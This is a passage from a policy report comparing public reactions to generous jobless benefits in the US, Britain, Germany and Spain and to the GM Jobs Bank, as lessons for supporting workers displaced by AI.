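Employers and politicians made most of the public complaints. Employers had to compete with the benefit for staff, and Republicans in Congress were bargaining over the next relief bill, so their statements are weak evidence of what cashiers and hospital janitors thought.

Some workers were angry. Katharine Thomas, a cashier at a food co-op in Wisconsin, told NPR in Michigan Public's *As 'Hero' Pay Ends, Essential Workers Wonder What They Are Worth* (2020) that "I felt very angry" about seeing people lose their jobs and get an extra $600 a week, which was almost Thomas's whole pay. Thomas asked the government to "help us, people who are still working", and did not ask for the benefit to be cut. In the same report, a Starbucks barista in Florida was annoyed that the company could apparently have afforded the extra $3 an hour all along. Peterson's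 *The $600 federal boost to unemployment checks* describes workers who found the system unfair and asked their bosses to lay them off. These people resented the arrangement, or their employer, more than the unemployed people who benefited. However, reporters chose whom to quote, and we cannot tell from a handful of interviews which reaction was most common.

Polls suggest that most people wanted the supplement to continue. Lambert (2020), in *$100 per week?*, reports a July 2020 survey of 2,802 adults in which 68% favoured extending the $600 beyond that month, including 86% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. Fleming-Wood and Schaffner, in *Out-Of-Work Americans Worry About Their Health and Finances*, found that about three-quarters of people who still had jobs favoured extending the benefits, which counts against a general backlash.

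People can support a benefit and still think it is unfair. In a survey by Money Done Right, a personal-finance website, about 60% of respondents said it was unfair that some unemployed people made more than people in work. The site is a weak source, and the figure may be well off. But it is compatible with the other polls, because someone like Thomas would have supported extending the benefit and also called it unfair. Asking only about fairness would overstate the demand for cuts, and asking only about extending benefits would miss the grievance.

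The pandemic also seems to have improved opinions of unemployed people, at least temporarily. Suomi, Schofield and Butterworth (2020), in *Unemployment, Employability and COVID19*, asked Australians to rate a fictional person described as employed, working on the minimum wage, unemployed, or unemployed and on benefits. They did this in November 2018 and again in May and June 2020, after Australia had doubled its unemployment benefit to more than the minimum wage. Respondents rated the unemployed characters below the employed ones both times, but the difference was smaller in 2020, and they rated benefit recipients as more employable and more conscientious than before. If generous benefits alone caused contempt, the difference should have widened. However, 39% of the second sample were out of work, against 21% of the first, which weakens the comparison because people may be kinder to characters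 who resemble them.

The sympathy had limits when people were asked whom they would hire. Bateson (2023), in *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps*, asked Americans to choose between fictional applicants for a hospitality job. Respondents were about 20% less likely to pick someone who had been out of work during the pandemic, whether the applicant had been laid off or had stopped work to supervise a child's schooling. They also thought such applicants less hardworking. By the control criterion, an employee whose restaurant closed by government order should not be blamed for losing the job.

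### Furlough in Britain

The British government dealt with the same closures by paying employers to keep people on the payroll. Under the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, an employee with no work to do received 80% of their usual wage, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could add the remaining 20%, but many did not. The scheme ran from March 2020 to September 2021, cost about £70 billion and covered 11.7 million jobs in total.

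Under British rules, the cashier sent home would have received $480 a week and the colleague still at work $600. People at work always earned at least as much as furloughed people on the same wage, so the American complaint that people sent home received more rarely arose. Britain could do this because employers calculated each payment and the tax authority could check claims against the monthly pay records it already held for every employee. The United States had no equivalent national system for unemployment benefits.

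Furloughed workers in Britain also still had an employer and a job to return to, so their neighbours had less reason to ask why they were not looking for work. The British unemployment rate rose only from about 4% to a little over 5%, while the US rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020. These figures overstate Britain's advantage, because its statistics counted furloughed people as employed.

In Britain, the divide was instead between people covered by furlough or the parallel scheme for the self-employed and people left out of both. People whose employers dismissed them instead of furloughing them relied on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, which paid a single adult about £95 a week plus help with rent. Two people from similar shops could therefore have very different incomes because their employers had made different decisions. Many freelancers and company directors got nothing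 from either scheme, and some of them formed a campaign group called ExcludedUK. They complained that the government had left them out, but did not generally ask it to pay furloughed people less.

Furlough makes sense when the job will come back. If an insurer has given its claims work to an AI system, paying it to keep the claims staff would only postpone their dismissal. The 80% rate is easier to reuse than the rest of the scheme, because a government with good pay records could also apply it to displaced workers.

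### Why the reaction in an emergency may mislead

In 2020 governments wanted people to stay at home for public health reasons, so there was little reason for the usual suspicion of people who live on benefits and do not work. Job losses were also so widespread that many people still in work could imagine being next. Rees-Jones, D'Attoma and colleagues (2022), in *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic and support for safety-net expansion*, found that people in harder-hit counties, and people who felt more at risk, were more likely to support lasting expansions of the safety net. Job losses from AI may come slowly and in particular occupations, and then fewer people would feel at risk.

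The federal government also borrowed the money for the supplement instead of raising taxes, and most people still in work received stimulus cheques of their own. A long-running programme for workers displaced by AI would probably need visible taxes, and it might give the people paying them nothing in return. These differences suggest that the 2020 polls overstate the support such a programme would have.

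Cashiers and hospital janitors risked infection for less money than unemployed people received at home, which made the comparison unusually painful. An office worker who keeps her job while an AI system replaces her colleagues takes no such risk, so she may resent a generous benefit less than they did.

*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) finds that the supplements had a much smaller effect on job finding than earlier studies of benefits would predict. It attributes about half of the difference to the supplements being temporary and coming when jobs were scarce, conditions that could recur in another recession. The rest reflects factors such as mass recalls by old employers, which the researchers do not expect to see again. A claims handler displaced by AI would have no recall to wait for. If a government paid her more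 than her old wage for years while other employers were hiring, the effect on her job search would probably be larger than in 2020.

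## Germany's citizen's benefit and the claim that work no longer pays

The American supplement was an emergency measure that lasted eighteen months, whereas Germans have argued for two decades about a permanent benefit for people out of work. At first most of the anger was directed at the politicians who had cut the benefit, but later much of it was directed at the people who received it.

### Hartz IV and the workers who had paid in

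Until the end of 2004, a German employee who lost a job first drew unemployment insurance, which paid 60% of the old net wage, or 67% for parents. Older employees could draw it for up to 32 months. Anyone still out of work after their insurance ran out moved to unemployment assistance, which paid 53% of the old net wage, or 57% for parents, with no fixed end date, as long as they had little other income or savings. People without the necessary work history relied on social assistance, which covered basic needs regardless of past wages.

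In January 2005 the government of the Social Democrat (SPD) chancellor Gerhard Schröder merged the two kinds of assistance into one basic benefit. Germans called it Hartz IV, after Peter Hartz, the Volkswagen personnel director whose commission had prepared the reforms. It paid a single adult in western Germany €345 a month plus rent and heating. The government also cut unemployment insurance to 12 months for most people and 18 months for those aged 55 or over.

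Suppose a single welder with 30 years of contributions had taken home €1,500 a month and paid €300 in rent. Under the old rules, assistance would have paid €795 a month for as long as the welder needed it. Hartz IV paid €645, plus a temporary supplement for two years. After that, the welder got the same amount as a neighbour with the same rent who had never had a job.

The welder lost €150 a month, a lot on that income, but the equal treatment probably caused as much offence as the lost money because it breached reciprocity. Workers had reason to see the old assistance as the second stage of their insurance because its amount had depended on their old wage, although it was funded by taxes and nobody had bought a right to it through insurance contributions.

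People still in work could see that they would face the same treatment a year or so after a layoff. In the summer of 2004 tens of thousands marched every Monday, most of them in eastern Germany. Trade unionists and former Social Democrats founded a rival party, which in 2007 became part of Die Linke (the Left). The SPD's share of the vote fell from 38.5% in 2002 to 23% in 2009, though Hartz IV was only one reason. In 2008 a later government gave way and extended unemployment insurance for older employees to as much as 24 months, but it left the basic benefit unchanged. This answered the complaint of people with long careers without helping those already on the benefit.

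In Germany, the insurance worker from the start of this report would get 60% of her net wage for a year, because she is too young for the extension. After that, the state would count her partner's pay against the basic benefit and probably give her nothing.

### The Bürgergeld of 2023

The SPD wanted to leave Hartz IV behind, and in January 2023 its coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP replaced it with the Bürgergeld, or citizen's benefit. The coalition had planned a six-month "trust period" in which job centres, the local offices that pay the benefit, could not cut anyone's payments. According to Gellermann, Ramos Lobato and Penz (2025), the plan failed in the committee that settles differences between the two chambers of parliament. They conclude that the reform was not a radical change of course. Most Christian Democrats voted for the resulting compromise.

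Penalties became milder. A first refusal of a job or course cost 10% of the standard rate for one month, a second 20% for two months and a third 30% for three months. During their first year, claimants could keep up to €40,000 in savings and the state paid their full rent. These rules mostly helped people who had recently lost good jobs, since few other claimants had €40,000 or an expensive flat.

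The standard rate for a single adult rose from €449 to €502 in January 2023 and to €563 a year later, an increase of 25% in two years. Prices were rising fast, and the coalition had changed the formula so the rate would follow recent inflation more closely. Inflation had fallen sharply by the time the second increase took effect, so the increase looked more generous than intended.

The Christian Democrats, the far-right AfD and employers attacked the benefit, and the FDP soon joined them while still in the government. In their manifesto for the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats complained that the benefit "reduces the incentive to take up work" (as translated in politjobs' *Basic income*). The Bavarian employers' association called for a complete break with the benefit in its foreword to a study by Schöb and Günther (2025), *Neuausrichtung des Bürgergelds*. Ortmann (2025), writing for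 Bavaria's civic education agency, notes that some people found the benefit unfair to those who "have to" work for their income.

Whether the benefit rose faster than wages, as critics often said, depends largely on the starting date. From January 2022 to January 2024 the minimum wage rose by 26%, from €9.82 to €12.41 an hour, slightly more than the benefit's standard rate, which rose by about 25%. But from October 2022, when a large increase had just taken effect, to January 2024, the minimum wage rose by only 3%. Workers who earned somewhat more than the minimum had the best reason to complain, because few of them got a 25% rise in either period.

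### Whether a full-time minimum-wage job pays more

*Lohnt sich Arbeit in Deutschland noch?* (Seils 2025) compares households in which one adult works 38 hours a week at the 2025 minimum wage of €12.82 with households of the same type living on the Bürgergeld alone. Seils works at the WSI, a research institute close to the trade unions. The figures are monthly national averages and include money for rent.

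| Household | With the job | On the benefit alone | Difference | Difference per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | €1,572 | €1,015 | €557 | €3.37 |
| Single parent, child aged 5 | €2,532 | €1,783 | €749 | €4.53 |
| Couple, children aged 5 and 14 | €3,414 | €2,754 | €660 | €3.99 |

The claim that people on the benefit have more than people in full-time work is therefore false for these households. The ifo Institute in Munich, which has no ties to the unions, reached the same conclusion for 2024 in *Working Always Means Higher Income in Germany* (2024). Andreas Peichl, one of its directors, called the politicians' claim "simply false". Böckler Impuls (2025), a magazine from the foundation that runs the WSI, reports similar figures by another researcher, Johannes Steffen.

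In *Bürgergeld und Lohnabstandsgebot* (2022), Haak and Schmidt of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy had reached a different result. They agreed that a single adult was clearly better off in work. But by their calculation, the benefit beat a full-time minimum-wage job for single parents with three teenagers, and couples gained little from working, even without children. Seils objects that they assumed rents that were too high. They used the maximum that local authorities accept as reasonable, which in Munich is €781 for a single person, while claimants there pay an average of €532. Assuming high rents makes the benefit look more generous because the state covers them.

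Top-up benefits matter more for families. The working couple in the table takes home €1,682 in wages and gets €510 in child benefit, which goes to nearly all parents. The other €1,222 of its income comes from a child supplement and a housing allowance, and the couple has to apply for both. Without them it would have €2,192, which is €562 less than the family on the Bürgergeld. The government has estimated that only about a third of eligible families claim the child supplement. Some working families may therefore have been worse off than neighbours on the benefit, as campaigners said, but only because they had not claimed money they were entitled to.

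A single person in a full-time job can hardly make the same complaint, since the job pays €531 more than the benefit even without top-ups. The person might still object that an extra €3.37 is a poor return for an hour's work, which is a judgement about fairness that the calculations cannot refute.

### What an extra hour adds

People on the benefit may work and keep part of their pay. The more they earn, the less the state adds:

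| Monthly pay before tax | Share kept of each extra euro | Gain from an extra hour at €12.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 100% | €12.82 |
| €100 to €520 | 20% | €2.56 |
| €520 to €1,000 | 30% | €3.85 |
| €1,000 to €1,200 (€1,500 for parents) | 10% | €1.28 |
| Above that, while still on the benefit | 0% | nothing |

A single person who earns €1,000 a month keeps the first €100, 20% of the next €420 and 30% of the remaining €480, a total of €328. This matches the difference in ifo's figures for 2024, in which such a person has €891 left after rent and someone on the benefit alone has €563. If the person's pay doubles to €2,000, ifo puts their income after rent at €1,020, only €129 more. At that year's minimum wage, earning the second €1,000 took about 81 extra hours a month, so each extra hour added about €1.60 to income after rent.

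*"Lohnt" sich Arbeit noch?* (Blömer, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the ifo figures, found a noticeable gap between income from work and income from the benefit, but also extremely weak incentives to work more in some cases. These weak incentives help to explain who combines a wage with the benefit. Most of these people work part-time or in very small jobs rather than full-time on low pay, according to research by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, reported by Pappelbaum (2025) in *IW-Bericht*.

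The critics' claim that work no longer pays was wrong for someone choosing between a full-time job and no job, but close to right for someone choosing between 20 hours and 35. Few campaign speeches made this distinction. The problem is also older than the Bürgergeld, because Hartz IV reduced payments in much the same way when people earned more.

### Who left work, and who wanted tougher rules

In the autumn of 2023 the trade association for cleaning companies reported that more than a quarter of the firms it surveyed knew of employees who had resigned, or threatened to, because of the benefit. National records did not show a rise in people leaving jobs for the benefit. However, Enzo Weber, an economist at the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, found that the reform reduced claimants' job-finding rate by about 6%. That is a real drawback, but far smaller than the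 debate suggested. As in the United States in 2021, a few resignations could seem like a trend to the firm that lost the staff.

*Germany's New Welfare Reform* (ad-hocnews, 2026) cites surveys from autumn 2025 and spring 2026 in which eight in ten Germans favoured harsher penalties for claimants who skip appointments or refuse work. Ad-hocnews is a weak source, but such a large majority is plausible because the question concerned people who break the rules rather than claimants in general.

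A majority that large must include most people in work. Germany has about 70 million adults, and roughly 46 million of them have a job. If a fifth of adults, or 14 million, did not favour harsher penalties and all of them had jobs, about 70% of people in work would still have favoured the penalties. We can't infer the views of low-paid workers in the same way, because they hold only about 6 million jobs and could in principle all be in the minority.

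There is little evidence that low-paid workers were the harshest critics. In the European survey of 2016, Germans in routine jobs were barely harsher than other employees towards people who refused work. *Triggerpunkte* (2023), a study of social conflict in Germany by the sociologists Steffen Mau, Thomas Lux and Linus Westheuser, describes group discussions in which working-class participants criticised people on benefits as well as the rich. These discussions are evidence that the resentment exists, but not that it grows as pay falls. Low-paid workers also have reasons to be lenient, since they are more likely than others to need the benefit and some already use it to top up their wages.

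Part of the discontent may be about wages. The DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin, reports that people in Germany think a fair income for their own work would be somewhat higher than what they now earn. It also cites a 2025 survey of about 1,000 claimants by Sanktionsfrei, a group that campaigns against benefit cuts, in which only 9% thought the standard rate allowed a dignified life. A cleaner could believe both that the rate is too low to live on and that the gap between it and a cleaner's wage is too small. Higher wages would address complaints about both low pay and the small gap, while lower benefits would address only the gap.

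### How workers voted in 2025

In the federal election of February 2025, the AfD doubled its share of the national vote to 20.8%, and 38% of manual workers voted for it, according to infratest dimap's exit poll. The SPD, which had introduced the Bürgergeld partly to win such voters back, fell to 12% among them. The Christian Democrats, who had campaigned hard against the benefit, won the election with 28.5%, but only 22% of manual workers voted for them.

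These figures are weak evidence of how voters judged the benefit. About a third of unemployed voters also chose the AfD, although it wanted stricter rules for the unemployed. In exit polls, AfD voters named migration and internal security as the most important issues far more often than anything else. Social security was a leading issue mainly for SPD and Left voters.

A stronger test would compare places where the benefit mattered more and less, as researchers did with Chinese imports, but the Bürgergeld changed everywhere on the same day. Differences in rent allow a rough version of this test, since low rents make the benefit smaller and the reward for work larger. By Seils's figures, a single minimum-wage worker gained €379 a month over the benefit in the district around Munich, but €662 in Nordhausen in Thuringia and €652 in the Vogtland district of Saxony. If a smaller gap between pay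 and benefit had meant more votes for the AfD, the party should have done best around Munich. Instead, it won roughly a tenth of the vote in the city of Munich and more than 37% in both Thuringia and Saxony.

Eastern Germany differs from Munich in many other ways, including lower wages, so this comparison does not rule out an effect. A worker in Saxony may also care less about the exact gap than about a neighbour who seems not to be trying. But there is no good evidence that the benefit changed many votes, and the regional pattern is a reason to doubt that it did.

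### Migration and inflation as rival explanations

Many observers think the dispute was largely about migration. In June 2022 Germany let refugees from Ukraine claim the basic benefit immediately, instead of the lower payments asylum seekers receive. About 700,000 later drew it. By 2024 almost half of recipients were not German citizens. In September 2022 Friedrich Merz, then leader of the opposition, accused Ukrainians of "welfare tourism" and apologised the next day.

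By the five criteria of deservingness, newly arrived refugees score high on need and control, because they did not choose the war they fled, but low on reciprocity and identity. Hartz IV had treated the welder like a neighbour who had never worked, and the Bürgergeld then treated the welder like someone who had arrived last month. Many immigrants in this dispute were recipients themselves, rather than a third party blamed for a decision made elsewhere. A poll that finds anger at "benefit recipients" may therefore be measuring hostility to migrants, disapproval of people who refuse work, or both.

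Inflation is the other possible cause of the resentment. Real wages in Germany fell by about 4% in 2022, and many employees were poorer when the two large increases in the benefit arrived. This probably explains why the complaint spread so quickly in 2023, after several years in which the much lower Hartz IV rates had caused little resentment of this sort. It explains less well why eight in ten people still wanted harsher penalties in 2026, since inflation was back near 2% in 2024 and the government has not raised the standard rate since January of that year. Prices did stay high after inflation fell, however, so some of the resentment could have persisted.

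### The law that replaced the benefit

Merz became chancellor in May 2025, leading a coalition with the SPD. The Bundestag passed the coalition's replacement for the Bürgergeld on 5 March 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, decided on 27 March not to contest it (Bundesrat, *Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze*, 2026). The main changes took effect on 1 July. The new rules below come from *Wichtige Hinweise im Zusammenhang mit der Geltung des Merkblattes SGB II* (2026), a leaflet from the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit).

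| Rule | Bürgergeld in 2023 | Grundsicherungsgeld from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal of a duty, such as a course | 10% cut for one month | 30% cut for three months |
| Refusal of a suitable job that is actually open | Same as above | Loss of the whole standard rate for up to two months |
| Missed appointments | 10% cut for one month | 30% cut for one month if repeated; payments stop after three in a row |
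| Savings a single claimant may keep | €40,000 in the first year, then €15,000 | €5,000 to €20,000, depending on age |
| Rent in the first year | Paid in full | Paid up to one and a half times the local limit |

A 2019 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court limited how far the coalition could cut benefits as a penalty. The court struck down cuts of more than 30% for most breaches, but left room for a full cut when someone refuses a real job that would support them.

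The savings rule is only weakly linked to reciprocity. Claimants aged 50 or over may keep €20,000 and those under 30 only €5,000, so the rule uses age as a proxy for a long working life. But a 55-year-old who has never had a job gets the same allowance and standard rate as a 55-year-old welder. The change also mainly affects people with savings. A displaced worker with €35,000 in the bank could have claimed the Bürgergeld at once, but now has to spend at least €15,000 first. Helena Steinhaus, the founder of Sanktionsfrei, told Memarnia (2026), in *Neue Grundsicherung tritt in Kraft*, that the tougher penalties also threatened people with jobs. Voters who wanted tougher treatment of people who refuse work may not have realised that the same law weakened their own protection.

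The law has so far saved almost nothing. n-tv's *Bürgergeld-Reform spart offenbar bisher kein Geld* (2026) reported in October that spending three months after the change was the same as a year earlier, although the Christian Democrats had promised to save billions. *Kaum Einsparungen*, from the regional news site inFranken, reports that costs have barely changed even though the number of recipients has fallen. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, put the saving at about €850 million a year for every 100,000 fewer recipients. Merz had spoken of saving €5 billion, which at that rate would require almost 600,000 people to leave the benefit. In 2023 job centres cut payments for refusing work or training only about 16,000 times, among nearly 4 million working-age claimants who were able to work. Penalties can make the benefit seem fairer to people still in work, but too few claimants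 refuse jobs for the penalties to save much money.

In late November 2026 the Bundestag voted to keep the standard rate at €563 until mid-2028, according to Klose's *Grundsicherung* (2026). The Bundestag's *Grüne fragen nach Deckelung der Regelbedarfe* (2026) reports that the Greens have challenged the freeze in a formal question to the government. The rate last rose in January 2024, so by mid-2028 it would have been unchanged for four and a half years. With inflation at 2% a year, it would then buy 8 to 9% less than in January 2024. The minimum wage is due to reach €14.60 in January 2027, 18% more than in January 2024.

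## Two negotiated settlements: Spanish coal miners and the US car industry's Jobs Bank

In Germany, parliament decides what unemployed people receive. Occasionally, workers about to lose their jobs have a union strong enough to negotiate their own terms. American car workers negotiated with their employers in 1984, and Spanish coal miners with their government in 2018. Both groups got far more than most other unemployed people in their countries. The governing party gained votes in the Spanish mining towns, but the American deal became a national embarrassment and the union gave it up.

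### What the Spanish miners got

Spanish coal mines employed about 45,000 people in 1990 and fewer than 1,700 at the end of 2017. They depended on subsidies, and a 2010 European Union decision let Spain keep subsidising uncompetitive mines only if they closed by the end of 2018. Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government took office in June 2018. Its minister for the ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, negotiated for six weeks with three unions and the mine owners' association. On 24 October they signed the *Framework Agreement for a Fair Transition of Coal Mining* (2018).

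Older miners could retire early on 72% of their gross pay until the normal retirement age, and the payments would rise in line with pensions. They needed either 25 years of contributions to the miners' insurance scheme or an "equivalent" age of 48. Spain adds up to half a year to a miner's age for each year in the hardest underground jobs, so a 43-year-old who had spent ten years at the coalface counted as 48. Miners with 20 to 24 years of service could also retire, on slightly less.

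Younger miners could take €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked. On those terms, the insurance worker who lost her job to an AI system after seven years would have received €10,000 and about eight months' pay. Miners could also claim unemployment benefit for the longest period the law allows, even if they had already used some of their entitlement. A job board offered them training, and they had priority for work restoring old mine sites. The ministry for the ecological transition expected about 400 people to use the board, which suggests that many miners were too young to retire (MITECO, 2019).

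The mining districts were to get €250 million between 2019 and 2023 for new businesses, infrastructure and the restoration of damaged land. *Spanish coal unions win landmark Just Transition deal*, published by the international union federation IndustriALL, gives €250 million as the size of the whole deal, but the agreement reserves that money for the districts and pays for early retirement separately. Under the previous coal plan, the government expected to spend €158 million on early retirement for 395 older workers over about twelve years, or €400,000 each, while severance payments averaged about €41,000.

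*Real Decreto-ley 25/2018* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018) gave these terms legal force in December 2018, and parliament approved it in January 2019. The conservative Partido Popular, the main opposition party, abstained. Taxpayers and polluters shared the cost. According to MITECO's *Aprobado el Real Decreto-ley que formaliza el acuerdo para la transición justa* (2018), the government planned to use €100 million from the sale of emissions permits in 2019 for climate policy and measures like these.

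### How the mining towns voted

Sánchez called an early election for April 2019. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared the Socialists' results in 108 municipalities in or near the affected coalfields with those in 416 other municipalities in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel. They measured how far the vote in each group had moved from its average in the four previous general elections. These are the shares in their simplest model:

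| Socialist share of the vote | Average, 2008–2016 | April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal towns | 36.1% | 37.8% | +1.7 points |
| Other towns | 30.6% | 30.5% | −0.1 points |
| Difference in change | | | +1.8 points |

The researchers assume that without the agreement both groups would have moved in step. They had done so before, as the gap between them in 2011, 2015 and 2016 stayed within 0.6 points of its 2008 level. The estimate stays at about 1.8 points when the researchers adjust for unemployment, education, age and migration, but the plausible range is wide, at roughly 0.5 to 3.1 points. Even a small gain is surprising for a government that had just agreed to close the local mines. Bolet and colleagues cite research by Stephanie Rickard in which Spain's governing parties lost 1.6 points in towns where a firm had moved jobs abroad.

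Miners alone could not have produced this gain. There were 1,677 of them, or about 16 per coal town. Towns in the study averaged about 4,200 residents, so perhaps 2,500 people voted in each, and 1.8% of those is 45 people. Towns differed a lot in size, and miners' families voted too, but much of the gain probably came from neighbours who would receive no payment themselves. In line with this, the researchers found no larger gain in towns where miners made up more of the population, although their figures for this came from the 2011 census.

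Bolet and colleagues give most of the credit to the unions, which held local meetings to explain the deal and publicly backed the Socialists before the vote. The Socialists' gain was about 1.7 points larger in the coal towns of Asturias, where more miners belong to a union, than in those of León and Teruel. This is weak evidence because it compares one province with two others. Asturias also has the state-owned mining company Hunosa, which employed 1,056 of the 1,677 miners and had its own plan for them.

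Bolet and colleagues also interviewed 11 people in 2022, whom their appendix lists as officials, politicians, a journalist and representatives of unions, business and the International Labour Organization. Union and business negotiators told them that both the payments to miners and the money for local industry had been crucial. The negotiators on each side had wanted the mines to close later, but they respected Ribera for being open about the date. A government official said the aim had been "to win the trust of the actors by honesty". None of the interviewees was an ordinary resident, so the interviews are better evidence of why the negotiators signed than of why residents voted as they did.

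The study provides much less evidence about taxpayers elsewhere. The Socialists' share of the vote also rose in other towns between 2016 and 2019, but the party might have gained even more there without the agreement. The rise therefore doesn't support Bolet and colleagues' inference that the agreement lost the party no support in those towns. A backlash was still unlikely, because most people who paid for the deal had little reason to notice it. Headlines about the transition made up 0.35% of all headlines in the regional newspapers but only 0.07% in the national ones, and the €250 million came to about €1 a year for each person in Spain.

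### The coalfields since 2019

The government has spent more than it promised. MITECO's *La vicepresidenta Ribera informa de los planes del Gobierno sobre transición justa* (2023) reports over €750 million in aid to the mining districts between the signing and the end of 2023. In 2021 the government signed a similar agreement with unions and electricity companies for all of Spain's coal power stations (MITECO, *El Gobierno firma con sindicatos y empresas el Acuerdo para la Transición*, 2021). Coal's share of the country's electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

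Spending is a weak measure of recovery, however. Earlier coal plans had also paid for infrastructure and new businesses, but according to the 2018 agreement, they had not stopped jobs and people from leaving. Between 2014 and 2016, for example, the government offered €149 million for larger business projects in the districts but awarded only €37 million, for projects that were supposed to create 908 jobs. Actúa, a small left-wing party, called the 2018 deal insufficient for the districts' survival, according to El Mirón de Soria's *Actúa, contra la "descarbonización exprés" del Gobierno*. Voters in April 2019 had seen almost none of the money, so they were responding to a promise, and the study ends too early to measure whether the Socialists kept those votes.

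### General Motors, robots and the Jobs Bank

By the early 1980s Japanese competition had eliminated tens of thousands of jobs at the American car companies, and General Motors (GM) planned to spend $24 billion on automation and more efficient production. Its workers were "scared, of course, of robots", a former president of the United Auto Workers (UAW) union recalled. According to *Detroit's Symbol of Dysfunction* (McCracken, 2006), a Wall Street Journal report based partly on union archives, GM itself proposed an "employee-development bank" on 8 August 1984 to train or find work for senior staff who would otherwise lose their jobs to better technology. It offered a three-year programme, costing up to $500 million, for people with ten years of service. After a strike spread to more than half the company, GM agreed to a six-year, $1 billion programme open to anyone who had worked there for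 a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1985) reports that the contract protected these workers from layoffs caused by new technology or by buying parts from other firms. GM's union members approved it by 138,410 votes to 102,528, so more than four in ten voted against. Ford workers accepted a similar deal by a wider margin. The bureau's *Major Agreements in 1984* (1985) found that pay rises in that year's large union contracts were the lowest on record, partly because workers cared more about job security. People still in work may therefore have helped pay for the protection by accepting smaller rises.

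The union expected the Jobs Bank to stay small because it thought GM would have to find people work rather than go on paying them to do nothing. At first both sides claimed victory, according to ATD's *Schools Out Forever*, an article in a training journal. But GM's new models sold worse than it had hoped. In 1990 the companies extended the programme to workers who lost their jobs because of slow sales, so it no longer covered only those displaced by automation. People could stay indefinitely and could refuse any job more than 50 miles from their old plant.

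By March 2006 the Jobs Bank held 14,700 people, of whom 7,500 worked for GM, 3,600 for the parts maker Delphi, 2,500 for Chrysler and 1,100 for Ford. A typical GM worker in it received about $31 an hour, or $64,500 a year. With health insurance and other benefits, each person cost the company $100,000 to $130,000, and the programme cost the industry an estimated $1.4 billion to $2 billion a year.

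### What people did all day

Workers had to do something the company approved, and many did useful things. One repaired a disabled friend's van and built ramps at the friend's house, and another worked on a doctorate in history. Texas Public Radio (2006) reported on a former builder of prototype cars who was restoring an old engine at a museum. At one union branch in Lansing, Michigan, about 600 of the 840 people in the programme were volunteering or studying.

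The other 240 or so received most of the publicity. McCracken describes a windowless former storage shed in Flint that workers called the "rubber room". They had to be there from 6 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., while a supervisor walked the aisles and signed them out to use the toilet. Jerry Mellon, who had worked for GM for 34 years, spent a week there reading magazines and sleeping across four chairs. Before that, he had taken company classes that involved crossword puzzles, Civil War films and Trivial Pursuit, and had attended a school for casino dealers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) also describes people who watched films while earning $26 an hour or more.

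The attendance rule was probably meant to make idleness unpleasant enough that people would choose something else. It worked on Mellon, who soon left to volunteer for a church. But it also gathered the least active people in one place, on a fixed schedule, where reporters could describe them.

### Union members and outsiders

The union was divided over the programme. An official at a Flint branch defended it as part of a "social contract" that stopped companies from moving jobs to Mexico and China, according to the newspaper report *Big 3 seek to shut jobs bank*. Members had a personal reason to agree, because any of them might need the programme after the next plant closure. Art Luna, who led the Lansing branch, praised what the volunteers did for schools and parks but said that some people just sat there and felt "they owe me this". A writer on the blog Flint Expats remembers, in *Autoworker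 Mythology* (2008), working union members complaining about colleagues who were paid $20 an hour to play cards. Even Mellon thought the programme had to end, saying "they've paid me like $400,000 over six years to do nothing".

Like the complaints of essential workers in 2020, these came from people who were still working. Most were about people who did nothing rather than about the pay guarantee itself. But they are a handful of remarks, one of them second-hand, and cannot show how most members felt.

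Outsiders objected to the whole arrangement. After McCracken's article, one newspaper reader compared workers who earned up to $100,000 for doing crosswords with migrants who risked their lives for a $5.15-an-hour job at McDonald's. Another promised never to buy an American car again and thought the workers should be ashamed. Unlike union members, these readers could not expect to use the Jobs Bank themselves, so they had no reason to see it as insurance. We don't know what jobs they did or how many people agreed with them. But their anger did not depend on public money, since in 2006 the companies were still paying and taxpayers contributed little beyond the ordinary unemployment benefits that some workers drew first.

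### The rescue of 2008

By the time the companies asked Congress for $34 billion in late 2008, buyouts and early retirement had emptied much of the Jobs Bank. The programme had already irritated customers, and the request made it an issue for taxpayers too. Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, attacked it. His state had a GM plant but also a large non-union Nissan factory, whose workers had no such guarantee. The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice* called the programme a "much-maligned symbol of Detroit's largesse". In spring 2009, *The Detroit version of the rubber room and reserve pool*, on the education news site Chalkbeat, compared New York teachers who drew full pay without teaching to workers in the Jobs Bank.

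On 3 December 2008 the union offered to suspend the programme. Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Suspend Jobs Bank* (2008) quotes a local union president as saying that the emergency meeting that day had not discussed cuts for active workers. The union therefore gave up the protection of its idle members first, though cuts for those in work followed in 2009. The government made ending the Jobs Bank a condition of $17.4 billion in loans to GM and Chrysler, and on 2 February 2009 the last 1,600 GM workers in it moved to unemployment benefits with a company supplement. Together these paid about 72% of their normal wages, down from nearly 100%, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009).

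At the 2006 cost per person, those 1,600 people cost GM between $160 million and $208 million a year, or about 1% of the loans. Ending the programme could not save the company, but members of Congress would have found it hard to defend a loan to a firm that still paid people to do crosswords.

### Why one deal won votes and the other became a liability

Two cases cannot settle this, because the deals differed in many ways and the evidence on each measures something different. We know how Spanish towns that received help voted, but not what people in Madrid thought. We know how some outsiders felt about the Jobs Bank, but not whether it changed any votes in Flint. The comparison can rule out some simple explanations and make others more plausible.

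| | Spanish coal agreement | Jobs Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 72% of gross pay for early retirees, a lump sum for others | Nearly 100% of wages |
| Main condition | Age or long service | One year of service |
| Who paid | The state | The companies, with federal loans from the end of 2008 |
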